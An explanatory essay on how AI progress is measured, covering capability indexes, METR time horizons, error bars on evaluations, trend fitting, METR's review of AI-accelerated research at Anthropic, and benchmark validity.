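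Real benchmark curves tend to be S-shaped, which limits how far anyone can redraw them. Lewis suggests using simulations to test how much this constrains the index's trends. The ECI's trends would be weak evidence if slight changes to the curves could turn steady progress into rapid acceleration, and much stronger evidence if that required distortions plainly absent from the data. Lewis expects the broad rise in the index to remain under most reasonable changes of curve. Whether the 2024 speed-up is partly an artefact of this kind is a separate dispute about trend fitting.

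### What the stricter Rasch model provides

The Rasch model makes a stricter assumption, that every question has the same slope. A lead of one unit then multiplies the odds of success by the same factor on every question, easy or hard. ECI points lack this property, since the same gain raises the odds far more on ARC-AGI than on WeirdML.

On a Rasch scale, "35 percent a year" could have an exact meaning: each year, the odds of success on every question rise by 35 percent.

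| Chance of success now | After one year |
|---|---|
| 5 percent | 6.6 percent |
| 40 percent | 47.4 percent |
| 80 percent | 84.4 percent |

To get this scale, researchers would have to discard every test whose slope differs from the rest, so they could not keep both WeirdML and ARC-AGI. A comment on *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* proposes a simpler method, treating each benchmark as a set of contests between pairs of models and calculating Elo ratings from the wins. This method needs many benchmarks because it ignores the size of each win.

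Both methods still measure success on tests rather than capability itself. The pupil with 6 correct answers out of 10 has odds of 1.5, and the pupil with 4 has odds of 0.67. The first pupil's lead is 50 percent in correct answers and 125 percent in odds, but neither figure measures how much better that pupil is at mathematics. Similarly, a model that beats another in 999 of 1,000 programming contests is not a thousand times better at programming.

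### A straight line or an exponential from the same results

METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, has natural units. Yet Lewis found that the logarithm of the horizon rises almost linearly with the raw score, the share of METR's tasks that a model solves. Each doubling of the horizon corresponds to about 6 more percentage points. If a model with a one-hour horizon solves 40 percent of the tasks, a model with a two-hour horizon would solve about 46 percent. The same improvement is therefore a 100 percent increase in horizon but only about a 15 percent increase in score.

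| Share of tasks solved | Relative gain in score | Time horizon | Relative gain in horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 percent | | 1 hour | |
| 46 percent | 15 percent | 2 hours | 100 percent |
| 52 percent | 13 percent | 4 hours | 100 percent |
| 58 percent | 12 percent | 8 hours | 100 percent |

Plotted on a chart, the scores would form a straight line and the horizons an exponential curve, although both come from the same attempts at the same tasks. On this pattern, a rise in score from 40 to 54 percent would mean 35 percent more tasks solved and a time horizon about 400 percent longer.

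The slope of 6 points per doubling reflects the spread of METR's task lengths. At that rate, going from 0 to 100 percent takes about 17 doublings, or a factor of roughly 100,000. A range from one second to about 29 hours spans that factor, and it is close to the range in METR's original collection. If the tasks are spread fairly evenly across that range on a logarithmic scale, each doubling of the horizon covers another 6 percent of them.

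The exponential trend is still a real finding, because METR measured the human times separately and the models' success did not have to fall with the logarithm of those times. The pattern also extends beyond METR's tasks. Epoch AI reports that when it launched the ECI, a gain of 5 points corresponded to roughly one doubling of the horizon. At that rate, a rise from 150 to 165 on the index is a 10 percent increase in the score and a 700 percent increase in the horizon. *WeirdML time horizons* converts scores on WeirdML into task lengths and finds a doubling about every five months. However, language models estimated its human times, and the few available checks suggest the estimates are too long.

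Lewis suggests that the exponential growth in time horizons may have more to do with people than with AI. The time someone needs for a task seems to grow exponentially as the task gets harder for them. A child who has not learned the multiplication tables may need several times as long as an adult to work out 7 × 8, and the adult may need weeks of study to answer an exam question that takes a doctoral student in mathematics an hour. Psychologists often model completion times with ability and difficulty as multipliers. METR's timings fit the idea, since outside contractors took many times as long as the regular programmers on the same problems. If each step up in difficulty multiplies the time people need, a model that improves by equal steps will have an exponentially growing horizon.

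Lewis cites METR's time horizon estimates of 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 and 719 minutes for Claude Opus 4.6. If a model's capability were equal to its horizon, the 426 minutes gained in this one update to one company's model would be a greater advance than all the progress from the first computers to Opus 4.5.

This jump is uncertain, because the interval for Opus 4.6 is so wide that its lower end is barely above the estimate for Opus 4.5. On the stricter 80 percent horizon, the jump was only about 40 percent as large as all earlier progress. But the argument does not depend on one pair of models, because whenever a quantity more than doubles, the latest gain exceeds all the earlier ones combined. Multiplying every horizon by a constant, to allow for messier work or a different field, would not change how the gains compare.

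If task length more than doubles in a year, it grows by more in that year than in all earlier years together, just as savings would. This is odd only if task length in minutes is taken as a measure of capability. Lewis concedes that our intuitions could be wrong, since we also hear loudness on a roughly logarithmic scale. But anyone who accepts an exponential scale for models has to accept it for people too, and on that scale the best mathematicians are many thousands of times more capable than a child. A model could be 100 times better than an average expert and still be far below the best.

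Raw score and time horizon cannot both be proportional to capability, because raw score rises linearly while time horizon grows exponentially. This supports the premise that at least some measures distort distances, but it does not show which of the two, if either, is right.

### Older disputes in psychology and education

Psychologists had this argument long before anyone tested language models. Stevens published his classification of scales after a committee of British scientists could not agree on whether sensations such as loudness could be measured. He defined measurement broadly, as assigning numbers to things according to rules. By his classification, Mokken's method gives an ordinal scale, and the ECI gives an interval scale if its curve is right. Time horizon is a ratio scale, but it measures task length rather than capability.

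The Australian psychologist Joel Michell objects that this definition makes measurement too easy. Whether intelligence is a quantity like length is an empirical question. Michell argues that psychologists have mostly skipped it by choosing a model that assumes a quantity and then reading off the numbers. A model's good fit to the data does not establish that the quantity exists, as the two versions of the ECI formula illustrate.

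Length passes the test because we can lay rods end to end. We can't add two models' abilities that way, but there are indirect checks. If capability and difficulty combine as the ECI formula requires, a model that beats another on one benchmark should beat it on every benchmark that can separate them. OpenAI's o3 and o3-mini ranked in opposite orders on two mathematics benchmarks, but one of the gaps was a single point and may be chance. The opposite strengths of the Claude and Gemini models in coding and vision are harder to attribute to chance. Such results do not behave like measurements of a single quantity, although the ECI's single number is a useful summary of them.

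The closest parallel to the ECI is in education, where researchers link tests for different ages. Eight-year-olds and twelve-year-olds take different tests, so researchers connect them through shared questions. They then study whether children learn faster or slower as they grow up, and whether weaker pupils fall further behind. The answers can depend on the linking method. Suppose one method gives a scale that is 2 raised to the power of another method's scale. Both scales put the pupils in the same order, but they can give different answers about growth.

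| Age | Weaker pupil | Stronger pupil | Gap | Weaker pupil, second scale | Stronger pupil, second scale | Gap, second scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 4.0 | 2.0 |
| 10 | 2.0 | 2.9 | 0.9 | 4.0 | 7.5 | 3.5 |
| 12 | 2.9 | 3.7 | 0.8 | 7.5 | 13.0 | 5.5 |

The gap between the pupils narrows on the first scale and widens on the second. If each test may have its own curve, we cannot choose between the scales from test results alone. But on both scales, the weaker pupil reaches the stronger one's level exactly two years later. Delays between AI models also stay the same when the scale changes, so it is safer to say that open-weight models reach a given level four months after closed ones than that they are 8 ECI points behind.

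### Straight lines and successful forecasts

The best argument for treating the ECI's steps as equal is that the index behaves regularly. Ho and colleagues chose the logistic curve for its simplicity and used no release dates or computing budgets in the fit, but the frontier still rose in a nearly straight line over time. Within three families of Meta's Llama models, capability also rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of the computing power used in training. On average, ten times the computing power added about 0.39 units, or 9 ECI points.

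These regularities make the index useful for comparing models and converting between measures, but they would hold equally well on the rival scale, where ten times the computing power multiplies c by about 1.5. Epoch AI's claim that equal jumps are equally impressive is harder to defend, since it does not match many users' impressions of successive GPT models.

Another defence is that useful forecasts are enough to justify a scale. A comment on *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* suggests that a trend may stay linear even on an axis chosen to make past progress look linear. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) takes a similar approach. It fits eight kinds of curve to past results and compares them mainly by how well they predict the following six months. It first takes the logarithm of METR's time horizons, because this makes progress roughly linear.

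Lewis's argument does not affect forecasts of scores and dates, because they are about the measured quantity and not about capability. But these forecasts cannot show which axis is right. If a horizon of one hour doubles every 131 days, it will be four hours after 262 days, whether it is plotted as a straight line on a logarithmic axis or as an exponential curve on a linear one. The axis can still influence which curve appears to forecast best. If the true horizon is four hours, forecasts of two and eight hours are equally wrong on a logarithmic axis, but on a linear axis the second error is twice as large.

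Prediction could do more to establish a scale for capability if a theory supported it. Early alcohol and mercury thermometers disagreed because the two liquids expand differently, and physicists eventually found a temperature scale that did not depend on any liquid. Lewis thinks AI research might follow the same path, perhaps starting from the regular effects of computing power, but doubts that it will be quick. Capability has few fixed points comparable to the freezing and boiling points of water.

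### Measures that matter in themselves

The remaining reply is to measure something people already value instead of looking for a scale of capability. *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* recommends natural units such as task length, the profits an AI agent earns, and how much faster people work with AI. Another comment on the essay suggests the share of people a model outperforms at a given task. That share is useful to an employer, but its steps are unequal, like those of IQ percentiles, and it cannot exceed 100 percent.

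Lewis considers money the least bad measure, because what someone will pay for a better model shows how much the improvement is worth to them. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes a measure in dollars that METR has proposed, called the expenditure horizon. METR compares what an AI agent and a person would each have to spend to achieve the same improvement. The horizon is the budget at which they do equally well. Below it, the agent achieves more for the same money.

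METR measured expenditure horizons on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. It estimated that people spend about 16 hours, or $2,500 at $150 an hour, on each 1 percent gain in speed. The six AI models it tested, with up to $10,000 per run, had horizons between $0 and $3,300. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real progress, while GPT-5.5 made the training about 1 percent faster and Claude Opus 4.8 about 1.5 percent faster.

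A rise in the expenditure horizon from $2,000 to $2,700 would be a gain of 35 percent. The earlier models had a horizon of $0, so percentage growth from their level is undefined. The horizon also depends on wages. If the programmers charged $75 an hour instead of $150, the budget at which they match the agent would fall, even though the agent had not changed.

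## From a set of scores to a yearly rate

Calculating a yearly rate requires at least two scores and the time between them. It also requires choosing which models represent each date, how to run the tests, which period to cover and what curve to fit to the results.

### Which models, and under what conditions

Most published trends include only frontier models, meaning those that beat every earlier model. The hypothetical year below shows how other choices change the result. Reasoning effort is a setting for how long a model works on a problem before it answers.

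| Series | Start | End | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best public model, highest reasoning effort | 40 | 54 | 35 percent |
| Best public model, standard reasoning effort | 40 | 48 | 20 percent |
| Best model, including unreleased ones | 43 | 62 | 44 percent |
| Average of all models on sale | 28 | 33 | 18 percent |

A company that wants to buy the best available model would look at the first row. Someone who wants to know what AI developers have already built needs the third, since developers often have stronger models than the ones they sell. Changing rows partway through a series is a mistake. For example, comparing a public model's 40 at the start with an unreleased model's 62 at the end gives growth of 55 percent.

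A series of record scores also rises a little through luck. Even if all models were equally good, the record would rise by about half a standard error as the number of releases grew from ten to 27. For recent leading models on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), that is about 1 point, which hardly matters over a year in which the frontier rises by 15 points or more but could matter over a month.

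The software that feeds tasks and tools to a model can also affect its score. When METR replaced its own testing system, Vivaria, with one called Inspect, it ran five models on the same tasks under both. GPT-4o's time horizon fell from 9.2 to 6.0 minutes, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose from 122 to 164 minutes. The increase from GPT-4o to Claude Sonnet 4.5 was therefore 13-fold under Vivaria and 27-fold under Inspect.

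Much of that difference is probably noise. The intervals are wide, and when METR ran three models on its newer set of tasks, the two systems gave nearly the same horizons. But in a task-by-task comparison, GPT-4o and o3 did significantly better under Vivaria, perhaps because its prompts suited them slightly better.

Extra attempts can raise a score without any change in the model. If a model has a 40 percent chance of solving each item on each attempt, and only its best attempt counts, a second attempt raises its expected score from 40 to 64 percent (1 − 0.6²). The real increase is usually smaller, because a model that fails a hard item once will often fail it again. METR runs each task several times but uses all the results, not just the best one.

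Tools such as web search or code execution raise the same issue. If the later model has them and the earlier one did not, the growth rate reflects improvement in the whole product, not just the model. That is fine for a claim about what users can get done, as long as its author says that the rate includes the effect of tools.

### How much of a gain could be chance

Suppose that two models each answer the same 200 items and score 40 and 54 percent. If we treat their results as independent, the standard error of the difference is:

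standard error = √(0.40 × 0.60 ÷ 200 + 0.54 × 0.46 ÷ 200) = 4.9 points

The 95 percent interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, so the gain of 14 points could be from about 4 to 24 points, or 11 to 59 percent of the starting score. The starting score is also uncertain, and allowing for this widens the range to between 9 and 67 percent.

Evan Miller, a researcher at Anthropic, recommended in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) that evaluators report standard errors and compare models item by item. Item-by-item comparison helps because two models tend to find the same items hard. For example, the later model might solve 70 of the 80 items that the earlier one solved, plus 38 others. Only 48 items then distinguish the two models, 38 in favour of the later one and 10 in favour of the earlier one:

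standard error = √(38 + 10 − (38 − 10)² ÷ 200) ÷ 200 = 3.3 points

The interval narrows to between 7.5 and 20.5 points, or 19 to 51 percent of the starting score, without any extra test questions. But narrowing it this way requires the results for each question, and many developers publish only totals.

Miller also advised evaluators to account for correlation between related items. If the 200 items consist of five questions on each of 40 texts, a model that misreads a text may get all five wrong. With a correlation of 0.3 between questions on the same text, the standard error is √(1 + 4 × 0.3) = 1.48 times as large as it would be if the questions were independent. The first interval would then run from about zero to 28 points. METR calculates its intervals by resampling whole families of similar tasks, as well as single tasks and runs, to account for this correlation.

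### Scaling a few months up to a year

An author who has results for only part of a year can convert them with this formula:

yearly factor = (end score ÷ start score)^(12 ÷ months between them)

If the best score rises from 40 to 42 percent in two months, the relative gain is 5 percent. Six such gains over a year multiply the score by 1.05⁶ = 1.34, which could appear in a headline as "about 35 percent a year". Adding 2 points every two months instead would give 30 percent, and multiplying the odds by the same factor every two months would give 31 percent.

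The conversion also magnifies the error. On a 200-item test, the interval around a 2-point gain runs from a fall of 8 points to a rise of 12. As a yearly rate, that interval runs from a fall of 72 percent to a rise of more than 360 percent. If the results are independent, the test would need about 4,600 items for a 2-point gain to exceed the margin of error.

The timing of releases makes growth rates measured over short periods unreliable, even with perfect tests. If a new model comes out every four months and improves the score by 10.5 percent each time, the score grows 35 percent a year. But a two-month period contains either one release or none, so the yearly rate calculated from it is either 82 percent or zero. Authors often write about progress just after an impressive release, when the rate looks highest.

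In 2026, Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* took Claude Mythos Preview's ECI score as a sign that Anthropic might have moved to a faster trend. Anthropic had fitted a line to its own version of the index, on which its best models gained 13.6 points a year. Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above that line, or about five months ahead of the trend. But Claude Opus 4.7, which came out later, was only 1.0 point above it. One model's distance from a trend line, large or small, is weak evidence about the trend.

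Lee is similarly cautious about Claude Opus 4.6, whose estimated time horizon of 12 hours was twice the record set two months earlier. If the horizon kept doubling every two months, it would grow 64-fold in a year. But the low end of METR's interval is 5 hours, which is below the earlier record and would mean the horizon had not grown.

### Eight curves for the same history

With results from several years, an author can fit a curve instead of comparing two dates. Different curves may describe the past almost identically but give very different forecasts. Suppose an index rises by 10 points one year and 15 the next. All four curves below pass exactly through these results.

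| Curve | Year 0 | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two straight lines, with a break after year 1 | 0 | 10 | 25 | 40 | 55 | 70 |
| Quadratic | 0 | 10 | 25 | 45 | 70 | 100 |
| Exponential | 0 | 10 | 25 | 48 | 81 | 132 |
| Hyperbolic | 0 | 10 | 25 | 50 | 100 | 250 |

The hyperbolic curve reaches infinity in year 6. Someone who says progress "is accelerating" could mean any of the last three, while the first describes a single change of pace.

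In its April 2026 study, Epoch AI used data on past models to test which kind of curve predicts best. It fitted eight curves to each of four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and an index based on WeirdML. The eight were the four above, a single straight line, a power law, a line that bends slowly upward, and a pair of lines, one for reasoning models and one for other models.

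Epoch AI also prepared the data in four ways:

- only models that set a record on release
- the main numbered models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, whether or not they set a record
- the best score available on each day
- the same daily series, but with a straight line between one record and the next

In the first two versions, a month with five releases can influence the curve five times as much as a month with one. The daily versions give every day equal weight. The last version also prevents more frequent releases from looking like faster progress.

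To imitate real forecasting, Epoch AI fitted each curve to the earliest results and measured how far its predictions were from all the later ones. It then added one more result to the early group and repeated the process. It judged the curves mainly by their error over the following six months. To check how robust the top ranking was, it left out one result, or one block of days, at a time and saw whether another curve came first.

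Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of a speed-up, and the conclusion held for all four ways of preparing the data. Separate lines for reasoning models and other models fit best overall, with reasoning models starting at a higher level and then improving two to three times as fast. Several other accelerating curves did nearly as well on each measure, so Epoch AI says it cannot give a precise growth rate.

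This is better evidence than a curve chosen because it looks right, though it still relies partly on hindsight, because Epoch AI included separate lines for reasoning models after it was known how well those models did. The higher starting level also matters for forecasts, because a growth rate measured across the switch to reasoning models includes a jump that may not happen again.

WeirdML showed no speed-up, and a single straight line predicted its results best. This is possibly because models get only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and developers had not focused on those conditions in recent training. There is also only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so the test could have missed a change of pace.

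The other three measures consist mostly of programming and mathematics. Computers can check answers in these fields, which makes it easy to train models on them by trial and error. Epoch AI warns that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks that are harder to check.

### Whether newer tests created the 2024 speed-up

In a separate analysis, Epoch AI found that the best ECI score rose 90 percent faster after April 2024. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 130 in June 2024 and Gemini 3 Pro scored 154 in November 2025, a rise of about 17 points a year. If that was 90 percent faster than before, the earlier rate was about 9 points a year. A line fitted to all the record-setting models would give slightly different rates. Growth in METR's time horizon sped up less, by 40 percent, in October 2024.

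The size of the increase depends on which models you count. According to Epoch AI, the top score among models without reasoning rose from 128.8 for GPT-4o in May 2024 to 135.8 for Gemini 2.0 Flash in February 2025. That is between 9 and 10 points a year, close to the old rate, so most of the faster growth came from reasoning models.

Gregory Lewis, who doubts that capability has a scale with equal steps, suggests that some of the speed-up may come from the tests. Researchers design new benchmarks to distinguish between the models available at the time, so the same improvement may change scores more on newer tests than on older ones. Steady progress would then appear to speed up once the newer tests dominated the data. Lewis argues that the agreement between the ECI and the time horizon does not confirm that the speed-up was real, because this effect could occur in both.

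METR's larger set of tasks, adopted in January 2026, gives this idea some support. Estimates for GPT-4 fell and those for recent models rose, which raised the number of doublings per year since 2023 by 26 percent. This fairly modest revision of the tests changed the growth rate by more than half as much as the 2024 speed-up in the time horizon did.

The WeirdML result also fits Lewis's explanation, since WeirdML gave every model the same problems and progress did not speed up. But it fits Epoch AI's explanation equally well, because WeirdML's restrictions may have kept reasoning models from showing their full ability.

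Lewis has not shown that the effect is large enough. To account for the whole change on the ECI, the tests that matter for recent models would have to be 1.9 times as sensitive to real ability as the earlier ones, without the difference showing up in the fit. The ECI estimates a separate slope for each test, which should capture at least part of such a difference. METR's time horizon uses the same tasks for old and new models and bases each task's length on how long it takes people. New tests therefore cannot gradually replace old ones, although a fixed set of tasks may still be more sensitive to ability at some lengths than at others.

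The timing does not settle the matter, because several harder tests appeared at about the same time as the first reasoning models. It would help to run models from 2022 to 2026 under identical conditions on one large, fixed test with items for every level of ability. But some of the older models are no longer available, which is partly why METR re-estimated only 14 of its 33 models in January.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

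Between August 12 and October 29, 2026, METR staff examined whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. They had access to test scores for unreleased models, data on computing power and staffing, and employee surveys. They also interviewed about 15 people. METR took no payment, but Anthropic let them use its models for free for the work.

The main published evidence comes from the AECI, Anthropic's version of the ECI. The AECI combines internal and public benchmarks using the same kind of statistical fit as the ECI, as hugobowne explains in *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, which METR describes as roughly two years of progress at the earlier rate in one year.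 Other ways of analysing the data give different ratios.

| Analysis | New rate ÷ old rate |
|---|---|
| METR's main estimate for Anthropic's models | 1.9 (95 percent interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Earlier estimate, without the newest unreleased models | about 1.7 |
| Range across METR's alternative analyses | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 |
| Claude Mythos treated as a one-off jump | about 1.4 |
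| METR's overall judgement | about 2, with 1.3 or 3 also plausible |

The interval of 1.5 to 2.8 covers only the statistical uncertainty within one analysis. The range of 1.1 to 2.9 is wider because it also covers uncertainty about which analysis is right, but the ends of that range are unusual results. Rodriguez reports in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that METR varied the statistical methods, the benchmarks and the models, and that almost every version showed progress at around twice the earlier pace.

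Unreleased models account for some of the estimated speed-up. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that three of them finished training between July and October 2026. Thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that adding the newest internal models raised the ratio from about 1.7, in an earlier Anthropic document, to 1.9. With public models alone, thezvi writes, one could still argue that Mythos was a single step up and the pace was otherwise unchanged.

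The philosopher Toby Ord makes a similar argument about the full data. Mythos came from a much larger training run, and such runs usually bring a one-off jump in ability. Allowing for that jump reduces the ratio to about 1.4. The results for Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 seem to fit this reading, but more releases will make it clearer whether the internal models continue a faster trend or only keep the higher level.

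*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) also stresses the lower ratio for all developers, which could have two explanations. Anthropic may have improved unusually slowly before October 2025 and then caught up. If its rate is now 20 points a year, an earlier rate of 10.5 gives a ratio of 1.9, while an earlier rate of 14.3 gives 1.4. Or rivals may have tuned their models more closely to the benchmarks, so that comparisons with them understate Anthropic's progress. Rodriguez reports that the economist Karthik Tadepalli checked the question with public data, expecting to cast doubt on METR's result, but ended up convinced by it.

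The public ECI shows little sign of a second speed-up. Its best score rose from 130 in June 2024 to 150 in August 2025 and 173 in late November 2026, about 18 points a year in both periods. This check is rough because it uses only three dates and leaves out unreleased models. The two indexes may also measure somewhat different things. Todd guesses in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Anthropic's contains more coding and multi-step tasks, while progress at the top of Epoch AI's depends more on mathematics.

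METR says its estimate may be too high because the AECI concentrates on tasks with checkable answers, because Anthropic's earlier growth was unusually low, or because causes other than AI contributed more than METR thinks. It says the estimate could also be too low because some growth rates have recently risen further and the AECI has sometimes understated changes in real-world impact. METR limits its conclusion to "well-specified tasks".

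METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speed-up. Its best guess, which it calls very uncertain, is that AI assistance explains about 80 percent of it, though other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. If the pace has doubled and the contributions add up, progress without AI assistance would be about 1.2 times as fast as before.

Readers cannot check most of the reasoning behind these judgements. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from the report, and removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR acknowledges that the public therefore has to rely on its judgement more than is ideal. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*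 (2026), McCandlish said the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster.

The missing evidence matters for Ord's objection. Rodriguez reports a reply from the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris, who says the test scores were only the part of METR's reasoning that Anthropic left in, not the main reason for its conclusion. That may well be true, but outsiders can judge only the published part, which is compatible with a ratio of 1.4.

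The exact ratio matters because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold at two years of progress in one. In August 2026 Anthropic said in a public document that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the private version put the central estimate just below two and called a value above two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in it. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. According to Rodriguez, Anthropic has since stated in a stock-market filing that it has crossed the threshold. Test scores cannot distinguish 1.97 from 2 when the interval is as wide as 1.5 to 2.8.

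### Why a ratio of rates is safer than a percentage

A percentage gain on an index depends on where its makers put the zero, but a ratio of rates, such as progress being 1.9 times as fast as before, is the same whatever zero and unit they choose.

The ratio is still meaningful only if equal steps along the scale represent equal gains in capability, which Epoch AI assumes when it calls its scale linear. On the rival version of the ECI scale, where c = e^C, a steady rise of 0.55 units of C a year takes c from 1 to 3 in two years and to 9 after four. The average gain in c is 1 unit a year in the first half and 3 in the second. Steady progress on the ECI scale is therefore three times as fast in the second half on the rival scale, although both scales predict the same test scores.

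The author also has to choose the date when the old rate ends and the new one begins. Trying many dates and keeping the one with the sharpest contrast tends to make the ratio of the new rate to the old too high. If progress was speeding up gradually, two straight lines will describe it poorly, and the ratio will depend on the length of each period.

Ratios from different companies are hard to compare. In October 2026 Google DeepMind reported that its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, so its ratio would be about 1. According to Decrypt's article on the report, *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*, the company attributed an above-trend score for its Gemini 4 Argon model to more computing power and organisational investment. AI wrote most of the company's production code, but about 88 percent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. Koray Kavukcuoglu,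 one of the lab's leaders, nevertheless said in an interview published in November that AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in recent gains.

The steady rate of improvement on DeepMind's index does not contradict METR's result for Anthropic, because the companies use different indexes and may have had different starting rates. It also does not show that DeepMind is progressing more slowly. On a shared scale, a developer that sped up from 8 to 15 points a year would have a ratio of 1.9, while one that stayed at 20 points a year would have a ratio of 1 but still be improving faster.

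## What a higher score shows about useful work

Even an accurate growth rate in test scores can give a poor idea of how much more useful models have become. Much depends on construct validity, which is how well a test measures the ability people say it measures. A construct is something nobody can measure directly, such as mathematical reasoning.

A test can rank models correctly but mismeasure how much they have improved. Suppose a mathematics test accepts answers only in a strict format. This year's model solves 50 percent of the problems but puts a fifth of its correct answers in the wrong format, so it scores 40. Next year's model solves 54 percent, makes no formatting mistakes and scores 54. The later model is better at mathematics, but its score is 35 percent higher while it solves only 8 percent more problems.

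*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes two standard checks. Tests of the same ability should give similar results (convergent validity), and their scores should be less closely related to scores on tests of other abilities (discriminant validity). Neither check is enough to confirm a growth rate. In the example, the strict test would rank the models in the same order as other mathematics tests but still exaggerate the gain.

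### A review of 445 benchmarks

Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, examined how well benchmark makers deal with this problem. They started with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences and searched the titles and abstracts for benchmarks of language models, which left 2,189. A language model screened out papers that did not fit, and 29 experts checked the remaining 522. They kept 445 and answered 21 questions about each. Their main findings were:

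- 78 percent of the papers defined the ability they set out to measure, but almost half of those definitions were contested.
- Fewer than 10 percent of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks.
- At least 27 percent relied partly on convenience sampling, which means using whatever questions were easy to get.
- 81 percent scored at least some answers by exact matching with a key.
- 16 percent used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare results.
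- 53 percent offered evidence that the benchmark measured what it was supposed to.

Convenience sampling can distort results in ways that are easy to miss. The AIME mathematics competition does not allow calculators, so its problems use numbers that keep the arithmetic simple. A model's AIME score therefore does not predict how well it handles larger numbers.

The percentages are approximate. Two reviewers independently assessed 46 of the papers and agreed only moderately (0.52 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement). The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies published without peer review. A benchmark with little evidence of validity may still be a good one. Bean and colleagues consider GSM8K generally valid for school mathematics, and worry mainly about people who read its scores as a measure of logical reasoning.

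Medicine has a similar shortage of realistic tests. R&D World's *Stanford HAI 2026 AI Index* (2026) reports on a review of more than 500 clinical AI studies. Nearly half of the studies used exam-style questions, and only 5 percent used real clinical data.

### Code that passes the tests but not the maintainers

Programming offers the best evidence on how scores relate to useful work, because projects have their own standards for accepting code. SWE-bench Verified grades a model's code change with two sets of tests. As Epoch AI explains, one set checks that the change fixes the problem and the other checks that it breaks nothing else. In a real project, a maintainer also reads the change and decides whether to merge it.

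For METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects reviewed 296 changes written by five AI models, ranging from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4.5. They also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had accepted years before. The maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written each change. They accepted only 68 percent of the human-written changes, so METR divided the models' acceptance rates by 0.68 to allow for the maintainers' inconsistency.

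After this adjustment, the maintainers would still have rejected about half of the AI changes that passed the tests. On average, the models' acceptance rate was 24 percentage points below their automated score. Some rejected changes were untidy or ignored the project's conventions, while others broke other code or did not fix the problem.

The comparison puts the models at a disadvantage because they had only one attempt, whereas a human programmer would usually revise the code after feedback. METR therefore does not conclude that the models were incapable of writing acceptable code. However, METR also told the maintainers to overlook missing tests, which favored the models.

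The evidence about growth is much weaker. The acceptance rate rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the automated score, with a standard error of 5.5. When METR included only models that were the best of their time, the difference shrank to 4.1 points a year, with a standard error of 12.1. In one of the three projects, the acceptance rate rose faster than the score.

Knowing that acceptance is lower than the score is not enough to correct a growth rate. Here are three ways in which a rise from 40 to 54 percent in the automated score could translate into accepted code:

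| Assumption | Start | End | Gain in points | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automated score | 40 | 54 | 14 | 35 percent |
| Maintainers reject half of the passing code at both dates | 20 | 27 | 7 | 35 percent |
| Acceptance is 24 points lower at both dates | 16 | 30 | 14 | 88 percent |
| Acceptance starts 24 points lower and rises 9.6 points less | 16 | 20.4 | 4.4 | 28 percent |

All three are roughly compatible with METR's results. The benchmark clearly overstates how much code is ready to use, but it could overstate or understate the yearly percentage.

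### Whether AI tools save programmers time

Another way to measure usefulness is to time people working with and without AI. METR's first trial, with data from February to June 2025, involved 16 experienced open-source programmers and 246 tasks from their own projects. METR decided at random whether the programmer could use AI on each task. Tasks took 19 percent longer with AI, with a 95 percent interval of 2 to 39 percent. The programmers believed that AI had made them 20 percent faster, as Dubach notes in *93% of developers use AI coding tools. Productivity hasn't moved*. The best models of the time could solve 40 to 52 percent of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, so AI with a respectable score could still slow down experts who knew their code well.

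A second trial began in August 2025 with 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reported that AI reduced the time per task by 18 percent for the ten programmers who had also taken part in the first trial, with an interval from 38 percent less time to 9 percent more. For the 47 new participants, the reduction was 4 percent, with an interval from 15 percent less time to 9 percent more.

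Taken at face value, the results for the returning programmers mean that AI-assisted work became 45 percent faster relative to unassisted work (1.19 ÷ 0.82 = 1.45). But the two trials' margins of error allow a gain of anywhere from about 5 to 100 percent. The second trial also had a worse problem.

Many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI, so some declined to take part, and 30 to 50 percent of the participants admitted to holding back tasks that they did not want to do by hand. One said they avoided tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without. Cutting pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably also made recruiting harder.

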